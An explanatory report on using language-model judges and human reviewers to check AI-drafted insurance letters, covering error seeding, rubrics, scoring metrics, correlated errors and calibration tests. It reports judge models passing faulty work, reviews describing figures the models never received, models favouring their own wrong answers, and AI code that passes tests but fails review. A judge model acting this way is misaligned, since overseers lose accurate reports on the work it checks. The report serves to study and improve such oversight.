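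Measuring the catch rate by seeding, or planting known errors, takes much less work. If the insurer added 100 faulty letters to a week's work and staff caught 65, the catch rate for that kind of error would probably lie between 56% and 74%. The share of faulty letters would rise only from 4% to 5%, which is unlikely to change how people read. Someone has to make the planted errors as subtle as real ones, and the software must stop those letters from going out. Reviewers may read more carefully if they know a test is under way, so small tests all year are better than one large test in an announced week.

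Having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge model's is called cognitive forcing. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it can reduce overreliance on AI, but they didn't test it. It is awkward to apply to a finished draft, since the draft is the model's answer. The insurer could ask the reviewer to enter the payment and deadline from the claim file before the letter appears on screen, then use software to compare those entries with the letter. This would catch many wrong numbers, but a reviewer who has entered both figures may feel that the checking is done and skim the reasoning.

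Organisations can also require reviewers to open the sources. This works best for false statements, such as a made-up court case or a misquoted clause, because the reviewer can check the output against the original. It doesn't help much with omissions. As *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, nothing in a legal draft reveals that an important precedent is missing, and the only way to find out is to repeat the research. The insurer's reviewer can find omissions more easily because the claim file is finite.

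The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. If boredom causes most of the misses, shorter sessions and a change of task should help, but Dewis and colleagues didn't test either. Rotation also has a drawback if it moves letters away from the people who know the claims.

### Reviewers who know the material

People varied widely around these averages. In the coding experiment, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, the 23 programmers in the middle group 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, but the middle group's result fits the same trend. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programming skill seems to have helped more than familiarity with the tool.

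General expertise wasn't enough for the physicians, who presumably knew that a sick child with signs of diabetes needs urgent care. They were reading about patients they had never met, whereas the reporters at Bergens Tidende check summaries of their own stories. Knowing the case may matter more than professional skill, though nobody has measured how many planted errors those reporters would catch. Someone who knows the subject can also make use of a bad draft. Another public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a section of state law and found the right one fairly quickly, even though the first answer was wrong.

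A poor average isn't a reason to replace every reviewer. The insurer's 65% could be the average for nine people who read equal numbers of letters, with three catching 85% of the faulty ones and six catching 55%. A judge model that catches 80% would do better than the six but worse than the three. With 100 seeded letters a week, each reviewer would see about 11, so the insurer would need roughly two months to tell the two groups apart with reasonable confidence. It could then keep the three on the letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

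## How an automated rating is made and which errors it misses

The insurer's judge model catches 80% of faulty letters when given one particular set of instructions and documents. With a vaguer rubric or fewer documents, it would miss more of them.

### One letter through a judge model

Suppose a customer claims £2,400 for damage from a burst pipe. The insurer will pay £1,900, because the policy requires the customer to pay the first £500. The draft letter states the right payment and cites the right clause, but it gives the customer 30 days to appeal when the policy allows 60.

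The insurer's software puts together a request to the judge model, starting with an instruction such as "Compare the letter with the documents below and decide whether it can go out." The rubric follows, and might require that the payment match the claim file, the appeal deadline match the policy, the cited clause support the decision, and the letter address every item the customer claimed for. A rubric that only requires an accurate and helpful letter doesn't specify which details the model should check.

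The rating also depends on which documents the software attaches. If it attaches the claim file but not the policy, the judge model has nothing to compare the 30-day deadline with and will probably pass the letter. With the policy attached, the model can find the mistake, although the relevant line is easier to miss in a 40-page policy.

Many requests also include worked examples. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a hamel.dev guide based on work with more than 30 companies, reproduces a request from Honeycomb, a software company whose model turned users' plain-English questions into database queries. The request contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and examples of good and bad queries with critiques from Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter. According to the guide, common mistakes are writing very short critiques and leaving out information that the expert had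 when judging.

The Honeycomb judge had to write its critique before its verdict. A language model produces text piece by piece, and what it has written influences what it writes next. If the insurer's judge model first writes that the letter gives 30 days and the policy gives 60, it is unlikely to then pass the letter. A model that has to give its verdict first can't base the verdict on that comparison.

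The software then reads the verdict and applies the release rule. If the judge model returns a score instead, such as 7 out of 10, the insurer also needs a pass mark, the lowest score at which a letter goes out.

The Honeycomb team revised its request over three rounds before the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of queries. Reading the judge's critiques also made Carter realise that his verdicts on some unusual cases had been inconsistent, so a disagreement between a judge model and an expert can come from the expert's error.

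### Pass/fail verdicts, scores and comparisons

The guide recommends pass/fail verdicts because nobody can say exactly what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and different raters will use the scale differently. This advice comes from experience, not from an experiment. With scores, however, a manager can stop more letters by raising the pass mark, without rewriting the rubric.

That only works if faulty letters get lower scores than sound ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two language models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read the papers without figures, they gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. With averages that close, no pass mark would separate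 good papers from bad ones well. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports similarly bunched scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7.

Newer models seem to use the scale better. In a later revision of *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) that used 2026 models, GPT-5.5 scored 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers. With an average score of 6 or more counted as an acceptance, its decisions matched the conference's for 80% of the papers, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers chose clear cases, leaving out papers with official scores between 4 and 6. GPT-5.5 may also have seen the original reviews during training, which is the reason Sharma and colleagues gave for avoiding GPT-5.

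Averaging scores across criteria can also hide a low score on one of them. Suppose the judge model gives the burst-pipe letter 10 each for payment, clause, completeness and tone, and 2 for the deadline. The average is 8.4, so the letter goes out if the pass mark is 8.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, avoid this in a coding benchmark for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They divide the criteria into blockers, which code must meet for an experienced programmer to accept it, and non-blockers, such as readability. Code that fails any blocker scores zero, however well it meets the other criteria. The insurer could treat a wrong deadline as a blocker and stiff wording as a non-blocker.

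A judge model can also compare two drafts and pick the better one. People find relative judgements easier to make consistently than absolute ones, and the same may be true of models. But the insurer can't use a comparison alone to decide whether to release a letter, because both drafts might contain the wrong deadline. Comparisons are more useful for choosing between two drafting models. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts comparing drafts could answer "both bad" as well as choosing one or declaring a tie, which keeps some of the information that a plain comparison loses.

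### Why overall agreement misleads

The share of correct verdicts can be a misleading measure of a judge model when most letters are sound. The insurer's judge model correctly stops 320 faulty letters and passes 9,120 sound ones, so its verdict is right for 94.4% of the 10,000. A rule that released every letter unread would be right for 96%, even though it would stop none of the faulty ones.

| | Judge model | Releasing everything |
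|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters stopped | 320 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Sound letters passed | 9,120 of 9,600 | 9,600 of 9,600 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 94.4% | 96% |
| Average of the two rates | 87.5% | 50% |

This happens because overall agreement counts every mistake equally and nearly all the letters are sound. The judge model makes 480 mistakes on sound letters and 80 on faulty ones. Releasing every letter produces only 400 mistakes, but in each one a faulty letter reaches a customer.

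The comparison depends heavily on how common faults are. With the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, the judge model would be right more often than the release-everything rule only if more than about 5.9% of letters were faulty. If half were faulty, the judge would be right about 87.5% of the time and the rule about 50%. Honeycomb's 90% agreement was informative because about half of its test queries were bad. With 90% agreement on the insurer's letters, a judge would be right less often than the release-everything rule.

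One alternative is to report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The guide recommends measuring recall, which is the catch rate if a faulty letter counts as the thing to find, and precision, the share of stopped letters that are faulty. The judge model's precision is 320 out of 800, or 40%. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the drafting model improved until only 1% of letters were faulty, the same judge would stop 80 faulty letters and 495 sound ones, and its precision would fall to about 14%.

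*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining the catch rate and the share of sound outputs that pass into a single number by averaging them. The insurer's judge scores 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%. Releasing every letter scores 50%, as does stopping letters at random. The measure contains the same information as Youden's *J*, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.75 here.

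*J* is particularly useful for comparing two drafting models. If a judge has false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of letters is faulty, it stops a share *f* + *Jp* of all letters. The insurer's judge stops 8% of letters when 4% are faulty and 6.5% when 2% are faulty. A real difference of 2 percentage points therefore appears as 1.5, and a lower *J* would shrink it further.

Balanced accuracy isn't enough to decide which judge to use for releasing letters, because it doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the insurer raises the pass mark, and the judge model then catches 90% of faulty letters but also stops 15% of sound ones. Balanced accuracy is still 87.5%, but 40 fewer faulty letters go out each week and staff have 960 more sound letters to recheck, which takes 32 hours at two minutes each. The extra rechecking may be worthwhile if the faults are missed appeal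 deadlines, but probably isn't if they are clumsy phrasing.

### What judge models miss

Real catch rates can be far lower than the insurer's 80%. To measure them, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the ICLR papers. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. One kind of edit changed a 2.25-fold speed-up in the introduction to 2.5-fold but left 2.25 in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or described a rising graph as falling.

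With an ordinary request for a review, the two models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%, though they still missed most of the errors. The increase suggests that the models had missed some errors because the original request didn't tell them to check.

The averages combine very different results for different models and kinds of error. Given only the text and no instruction to verify, Pixtral-Large detected 67% of invalid statistical claims and 36% of contradictory numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL detected 28% and 1%. Neither detected any reversed trends, such as a paper stating that accuracy falls with depth when its tables show a rise. A judge model with this pattern might catch some wrong sums in the insurer's letters but miss a letter that tells a customer a loss is covered when it isn't.

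The models found fewer errors when they had the figures as well as the text, yet they gave the papers higher scores. When they had only the text, half of the reviews described figures that the models had never received. A judge model could similarly write that the appeal deadline matches the policy when nobody had attached the policy. The insurer's software should therefore confirm that every document is present before it requests a verdict.

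These percentages are a poor guide to the best judge models in late 2026. Both models are older, with downloadable weights, and current models are much stronger. Reviewing a whole research paper is also harder than comparing a letter with a claim file. Pixtral-Large's results need extra caution because the same model had proposed the errors and later decided whether each review had found them, although Alharbi checked a sample of 63 of those decisions and agreed with 92%. No people searched for the same errors, so the audit can't show whether human reviewers would have done better. The variation between kinds of error will probably hold up longer than the 12% figure.

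Zhao and colleagues compared a judge model's choices with those of experts. They recruited 105 researchers to compare literature reviews (summaries of the research on a topic) written by AI systems and people. The researchers saw two anonymous reviews at a time on a subject they knew and said which was better on five criteria. The judge model, Qwen3-235B, then chose between the reviews in 500 of these comparisons, with only a minimal instruction.

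The team used the choices to rank the sources of the drafts, then measured the correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts', where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.552 for coverage (which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers) and 0.442 for claim support (which draft backs its claims more reliably with citations). That difference makes sense, because it is easier to notice that a well-known paper is missing than to confirm that a cited paper supports a sentence.

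In individual comparisons, however, the judge model agreed with the experts 55.4% of the time on claim support, while the experts agreed with one another only 55.6% of the time. On coverage, the judge agreed with the experts 58.6% of the time, while they agreed with one another 83.3% of the time. The judge's figures aren't strictly comparable with the experts', because the judge received half credit whenever the experts had no preference. Still, the judge's low result on claim support may mostly reflect disagreement among the experts, and it fell furthest short of them on coverage and overall usefulness.

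Better instructions narrowed the gap. When the researchers gave the judge model examples of similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, plus research suggestions from human-written drafts, its correlation rose from 0.442 to 0.673 on claim support and from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness. The correlation on coverage rose only from 0.552 to 0.576. The insurer could build up such examples from letters that its best reviewers have stopped, adding a sentence or two on why each was stopped.

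### When code passes its tests but a reviewer rejects it

Software tests are fixed checks that run a program and compare the result with the expected one. Anthropic's guidance for developers describes grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method. But code that passes its tests may still not get a reviewer's approval, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured this gap.

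In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of the agent's solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the main thing it was supposed to. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

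Four solutions is a very small sample, and the researchers don't run those projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger and better-controlled study. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

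The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had gone into the software. To allow for this, METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so treating every rejection as a fault in the AI's code would have exaggerated the problem.

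Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but in other cases the code broke something else or didn't solve the original problem. The tests rejected few valid solutions. Maintainers looked at 27 tasks on which the tests had rejected AI solutions and found a valid solution among the rejects for only one. That may be better than usual, because people had already screened these tasks for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests can be too strict when they were written to check one particular change. Still, when a letter fails a fixed check, the insurer usually has good reason to stop it.

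METR doesn't conclude that the AI models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after getting comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automated checks, though they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

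Some of the missed errors are faults that no test of the program's behaviour could find. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changed the function, for example to save warnings to a file, the change would affect only the first line of each.

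FrontierCode uses a different method for each kind of fault. Tests check whether the code works, ordinary commands check formatting, and limits on which files may change catch unnecessary edits. The benchmark checks the tests that an agent writes by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A judge model assesses only the remaining qualities, such as readability.

### Length, position and machine-written text

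Judge models' ratings can also depend on things unrelated to correctness. Earlier research found that language models tend to rate longer answers higher, but this doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Li and colleagues had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR papers. The AI papers were shorter, yet all three judge models gave them higher average scores.

A judge model comparing two drafts may favour one because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and to distrust any verdict that changes. Zhao and colleagues randomised the order for their experts but ran the judge model only once per comparison, so their results don't show how much order affected it. The insurer avoids this problem when it rates one letter at a time.

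The evidence on machine-written text is more mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than the human ones. People with graduate training in computer science then compared the 15 pairs in which the judge had most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Choosing the most extreme pairs overstates how often people and the judge disagree. But the AI papers also contained predicted results instead of real experiments, and judges given only the finished text could not detect this.

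Zhao and colleagues found a much larger effect. Experts ranked the human-written literature reviews first of ten, but the judge model ranked them eighth. The judge's overall order of the nine AI systems differed from the experts' only by two swaps between neighbours, so most of the disagreement about overall usefulness came from the human-written reviews.

Sharma and colleagues complicate the claim that models favour machine-written work. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using word patterns to estimate which texts people had written with AI help. At ICLR, reviews written with AI help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between these two figures fell to about 0.10, which could be chance, when the researchers compared reviews of the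 same paper. Among accepted papers there was no clear difference.

Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. People still decided the scores in most of this data, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself. It gave higher scores than people did to both human-written and AI-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, it again showed no extra favour to the AI-assisted ones.

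The studies may be measuring different things. The AI-assisted papers in Sharma and colleagues' study still had human authors, while the AI systems in the other two studies wrote whole drafts. Li and colleagues also had a model reword human papers without changing their content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had reworded 40% of the text. Wording alone can therefore raise a score, although clearer wording might deserve a slightly higher score.

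For the insurer, leniency towards weak work is the more serious problem, because the judge model is mainly there to stop bad letters. A preference for machine-written text matters less while a model drafts every letter. It could matter when staff correct a letter and send it through the judge again, since the corrected version might score lower than the faulty original.

Alharbi tested for prestige bias by attaching famous or obscure universities to the same papers, and found no difference in scores or in the errors detected. But Li and colleagues found a bias related to subject matter. Papers about the risks and failures of AI scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. If judge models also give lower scores to letters with bad news, most of the insurer's false alarms would be on refusal letters. The insurer could check this by comparing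 the false-alarm rates for letters that refuse a claim and letters that approve one.

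## Errors that the judge shares with the model it rates

Suppose the insurer's judge model misses 20% of faulty letters and staff miss 35%. Multiplying these rates to estimate how many letters get past both assumes that the letters the judge misses are no harder for staff than the ones it catches. Under that assumption, the judge would pass 80 of the 400 faulty letters each week. Staff who read everything it passed would catch 52 of them and miss 28, or 7% of all faulty letters.

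If staff catch only 30% of the faulty letters that the judge misses, 56 escape, twice as many as if they caught 65%. Staff could still have a 65% catch rate across all faulty letters, provided they would have caught 74% of those the judge stops. The two overall catch rates are consistent with anywhere from no escaped letters, if staff catch everything the judge misses, to 80, if they catch none of it. So a second check is only worth having if it fails on different letters from the first. Reading the 9,200 letters that pass would take staff about 307 hours a week. That is 6 hours for each faulty letter they catch if they catch 65% of the judge's misses, and 13 hours if they catch 30%.

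Shared errors are mistakes that two models, or a model and its judge, make on the same items more often than chance predicts. Suppose an insurance policy excludes damage from gradual leaks, and the drafting model wrongly applies this exclusion to a burst pipe and writes a letter refusing the claim. A judge that makes the same mistake will pass the letter.

The judge's 80% catch rate already accounts for errors it shares with the drafting model if the insurer measured the rate on real letters from that model. If staff planted the errors, it probably doesn't, because people inventing errors are unlikely to reproduce the model's own misreadings. The rate could also change if the insurer switched to a different drafting model.

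### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

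The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had given the same one, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. These errors come partly from the design, because the judge never read the answers it was grading. The insurer's judge is given the claim file, so it has a chance to correct a wrong first guess.

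*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine judge models decided, without an answer key, whether written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions were right. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions showed how accurate each model was and how far its mistakes overlapped with the judge's. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

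All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Similarity here is (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate. Adjusting for *e* is necessary because accurate models agree often even if they are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

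Goel and colleagues also applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers couldn't show what caused the trend.

A judge can miss fewer faulty letters even if its errors overlap more with those of staff. Suppose a better judge missed only 20 of the 400 faulty letters, and staff would have missed the same 20. The insurer would still be better off with that judge alone than with its present judge followed by staff whose errors are independent of the judge's, since that arrangement misses 28.

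A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. The insurer's judge passes 20% of faulty letters. If another model wrote those letters, these ratios would imply that the judge passes between 37% and 68% of its own faulty letters. Medical images are very different from claims letters, so the range is only an illustration, but it is a good reason not to let the drafting model approve its own drafts.

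### How many judges a panel is worth

An organisation might try to compensate for one judge's blind spots by having several judges vote. The effective number of judges estimates how much independent evidence such a panel provides. For *n* judges it is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The panel is worth *n* judges if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but only one if they all fail on the same items (*r* = 1).

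The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of *n* independent verdicts has 1/*n* the variance of a single verdict. When the verdicts are correlated, averaging reduces the variance less, and the formula gives the number of independent verdicts that would reduce it by the same amount.

For ten judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.21, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reported both figures, 0.206 and 3.51 before rounding, for a real panel that picked the better of two answers. The ten judges were five small models with downloadable weights, each used with two prompts. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1/*r*, or about 4.8.

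Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and got an effective number of 2.2. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had labelled the same item, whereas Hossain and colleagues counted departures from a benchmark's preferred answer. Some of what Kohli counted as error may be a reasonable minority view on items where people disagree. That can't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

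*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges that labelled e-commerce data.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| E-commerce labelling (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

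Kohli also estimated how much the correlated errors reduce the panel's accuracy. The panel's majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if the same judges had erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The insurer therefore shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as near-proof that a letter is sound.

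The effective number doesn't measure how accurate a panel is. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11, including five small models, had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time.

A low correlation between judges' votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered a dataset so that the judges most swayed by the order of the answers tended to be wrong together. The correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

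### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Rewording the prompt seems to have very little effect. Kohli tried new wording, reversed the order of the labels and made the judges' output more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason step by step raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%. Written reasoning may still help an individual judge, as it seemed to at Honeycomb, but it doesn't make several judges independent.

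There is better evidence for choosing a judge from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For the insurer's judge, this is 99.1% minus 96%, or 3.1 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking another family's. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

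The benefit was also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge can test a solution without first solving the problem, than for questions of fact, where it needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. Checking a payment in a letter is more like checking a puzzle if the judge has the figures to add up, while checking a claim about what the law requires is more like checking an answer to a factual question.

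Lu, Teehan and colleagues counted two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models as separate families, so a judge from a different family may still come from the same developer. A judge from a different developer may not help much if both models are among the strongest. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among models in Google's Gemini family. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

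The judge also has to be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 detect errors in difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, marked almost everything as correct. GPT-5 caught a smaller share of Gemini's errors than of its own, so using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

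*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second reviewer should be a different model. It used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The two reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors individually. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors rather than 85.

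Song's figures are rough because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Planted errors also can't show whether Claude would have overlooked its own natural mistakes.

The evidence on panels is divided. Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, but the one in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. The insurer could also stop a letter if either of two judges objects, rather than take a majority vote. If each catches 80% of faulty letters and their errors are independent, only 16 faulty letters escape each week. If their misses are correlated at 0.56, as the errors of the three leading models were, about 52 escape. That is still fewer than the 80 that escape a single judge, but up to 936 sound letters would need rechecking instead of 480. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging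 several judges can't remove an error they all share.

Tools that look up facts give the judge information from outside the model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that splits a long answer into separate statements and searches the web for each. It had to choose between two answers, one of which contained added factual errors. Web search raised a simple judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%. It raised the accuracy of a judge with more detailed instructions only from 78% to 80%, so a better prompt could provide much of the improvement without search. Results on mathematics were mixed. A language model still interprets the search results, so it can misread a page in the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

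Checking against the organisation's own records is more promising for the insurer, because most of its serious errors contradict something in a file. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a university policy assistant whose judge received the same policy passages as the assistant. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge gave answers an average of 1.67 for sticking to those passages, close to the human raters' 1.63. For correctness, the judge averaged 1.44 and the human raters 1.24. Close averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. The wider gap on correctness makes sense, because an answer can faithfully follow the wrong passage.

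The same thing could happen with the insurer's letters. If the software gives last year's policy to both the drafting model and the judge, they will agree on the wrong deadline, even if different companies built them. The insurer could reduce this risk by having separate software retrieve the policy for the judge. For sums and dates, a fixed check is even better, because it can't share a language model's misreading.

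Giving a judge trusted answers can make it strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers about statutes with those of human raters, who had the official answer to each question. The judge rejected about 97% of the answers that the raters considered wrong, but also 15% of those they considered good, sometimes because an answer was less specific than it could have been. The insurer has no official version of each letter, only the facts that should be in it.

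Human labels can reveal the errors a judge shares with other models, though they don't make the judge more independent. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers, and Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate a panel's accuracy and shared errors. The insurer would need many more if it chose letters at random, because only about four in 100 would be faulty and the judge would miss perhaps one of those, which is too few to show a pattern. Once the insurer finds a pattern, such as a clause that both models misread, it can add a line to the rubric or write a fixed check for it.

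### Whether people are any more independent

Human reviewers share errors too. They may all have learned the same misreading of a policy, and automation bias can lead them all to accept the same mistake in a draft. If staff mostly miss the errors that the judge misses, removing staff review loses less than estimates that assume independent errors suggest.

The best evidence on shared errors comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 written cases. An individual physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. Part of that drop occurs because some cases are hard for everyone. Groups of five physicians still found the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed.

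When the models were wrong, they also matched one another's wrong diagnoses more often than they matched a physician's. Kohli's estimates also suggest that models share more errors than people do. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same datasets. The human figures come from pooled labels that treat all the people as interchangeable, so they can't show whether particular colleagues tend to make the same errors.

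If the insurer's staff lost effectiveness in the same proportion as the physicians, they would catch 38% to 48% of the judge's misses, and 41 to 49 faulty letters would escape each week. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. If the insurer instead added a second judge that strongly shared the first one's errors, about 52 would escape. On these rough figures, staff who read everything the first judge passes would stop 3 to 11 more faulty letters a week than a second judge would, but the reading would take them about 307 hours.

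## Testing whether a rating can stand in for a reviewer

All of these estimates assume that the insurer knows how often its judge model is wrong. To find out, it needs a calibration set, a collection of letters that both people and the judge model have rated. How it should use the set depends on what it wants from the judge.

A judge used to decide which letters go out should be about as good as a reviewer at assessing each letter. If managers only want to know how many faulty letters the drafting model writes, the total has to be right, and errors on individual letters matter less. A judge can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. The insurer's judge catches more faulty letters than staff do, but it stops 8% of letters when only 4% are faulty, so its raw total is double the true number. A judge that stopped 4% of letters at random would get the total right but be useless for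 deciding which letters to release.

### Comparing the judge with one person at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of individual verdicts that doesn't need an answer key. It compares the judge model with a small group of people who rate the same items. The judge does well if its verdicts match the rest of the group's about as closely as a typical member's do.

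The insurer could ask three experienced claims handlers to rate the same 100 letters separately, and have the judge rate them too. It then sets aside the first handler's ratings and counts, for each letter, how many of the other two handlers agree with the judge and how many agree with the first handler. Whichever has more agreement scores a point, and a tie gives both a point. Suppose the judge scores on 88 letters and the first handler on 92. They tied on 80 letters, the handler had more agreement on 12, and the judge had more on 8.

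Because a judge model is much cheaper than a person, the test gives it an allowance, ε. The judge beats the handler if

judge's score > handler's score − ε

by more than chance would explain. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for people hired online to do small tasks. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's 0.88 has to beat only 0.72, which it does easily. With 0.1 it has to beat 0.82, and on 100 letters a lead of that size could be luck.

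The insurer then repeats the comparison with the second handler left out, and again with the third. Because the judge has three chances to win by chance alone, a standard statistical correction requires stronger evidence from each comparison. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the handlers, here two of the three.

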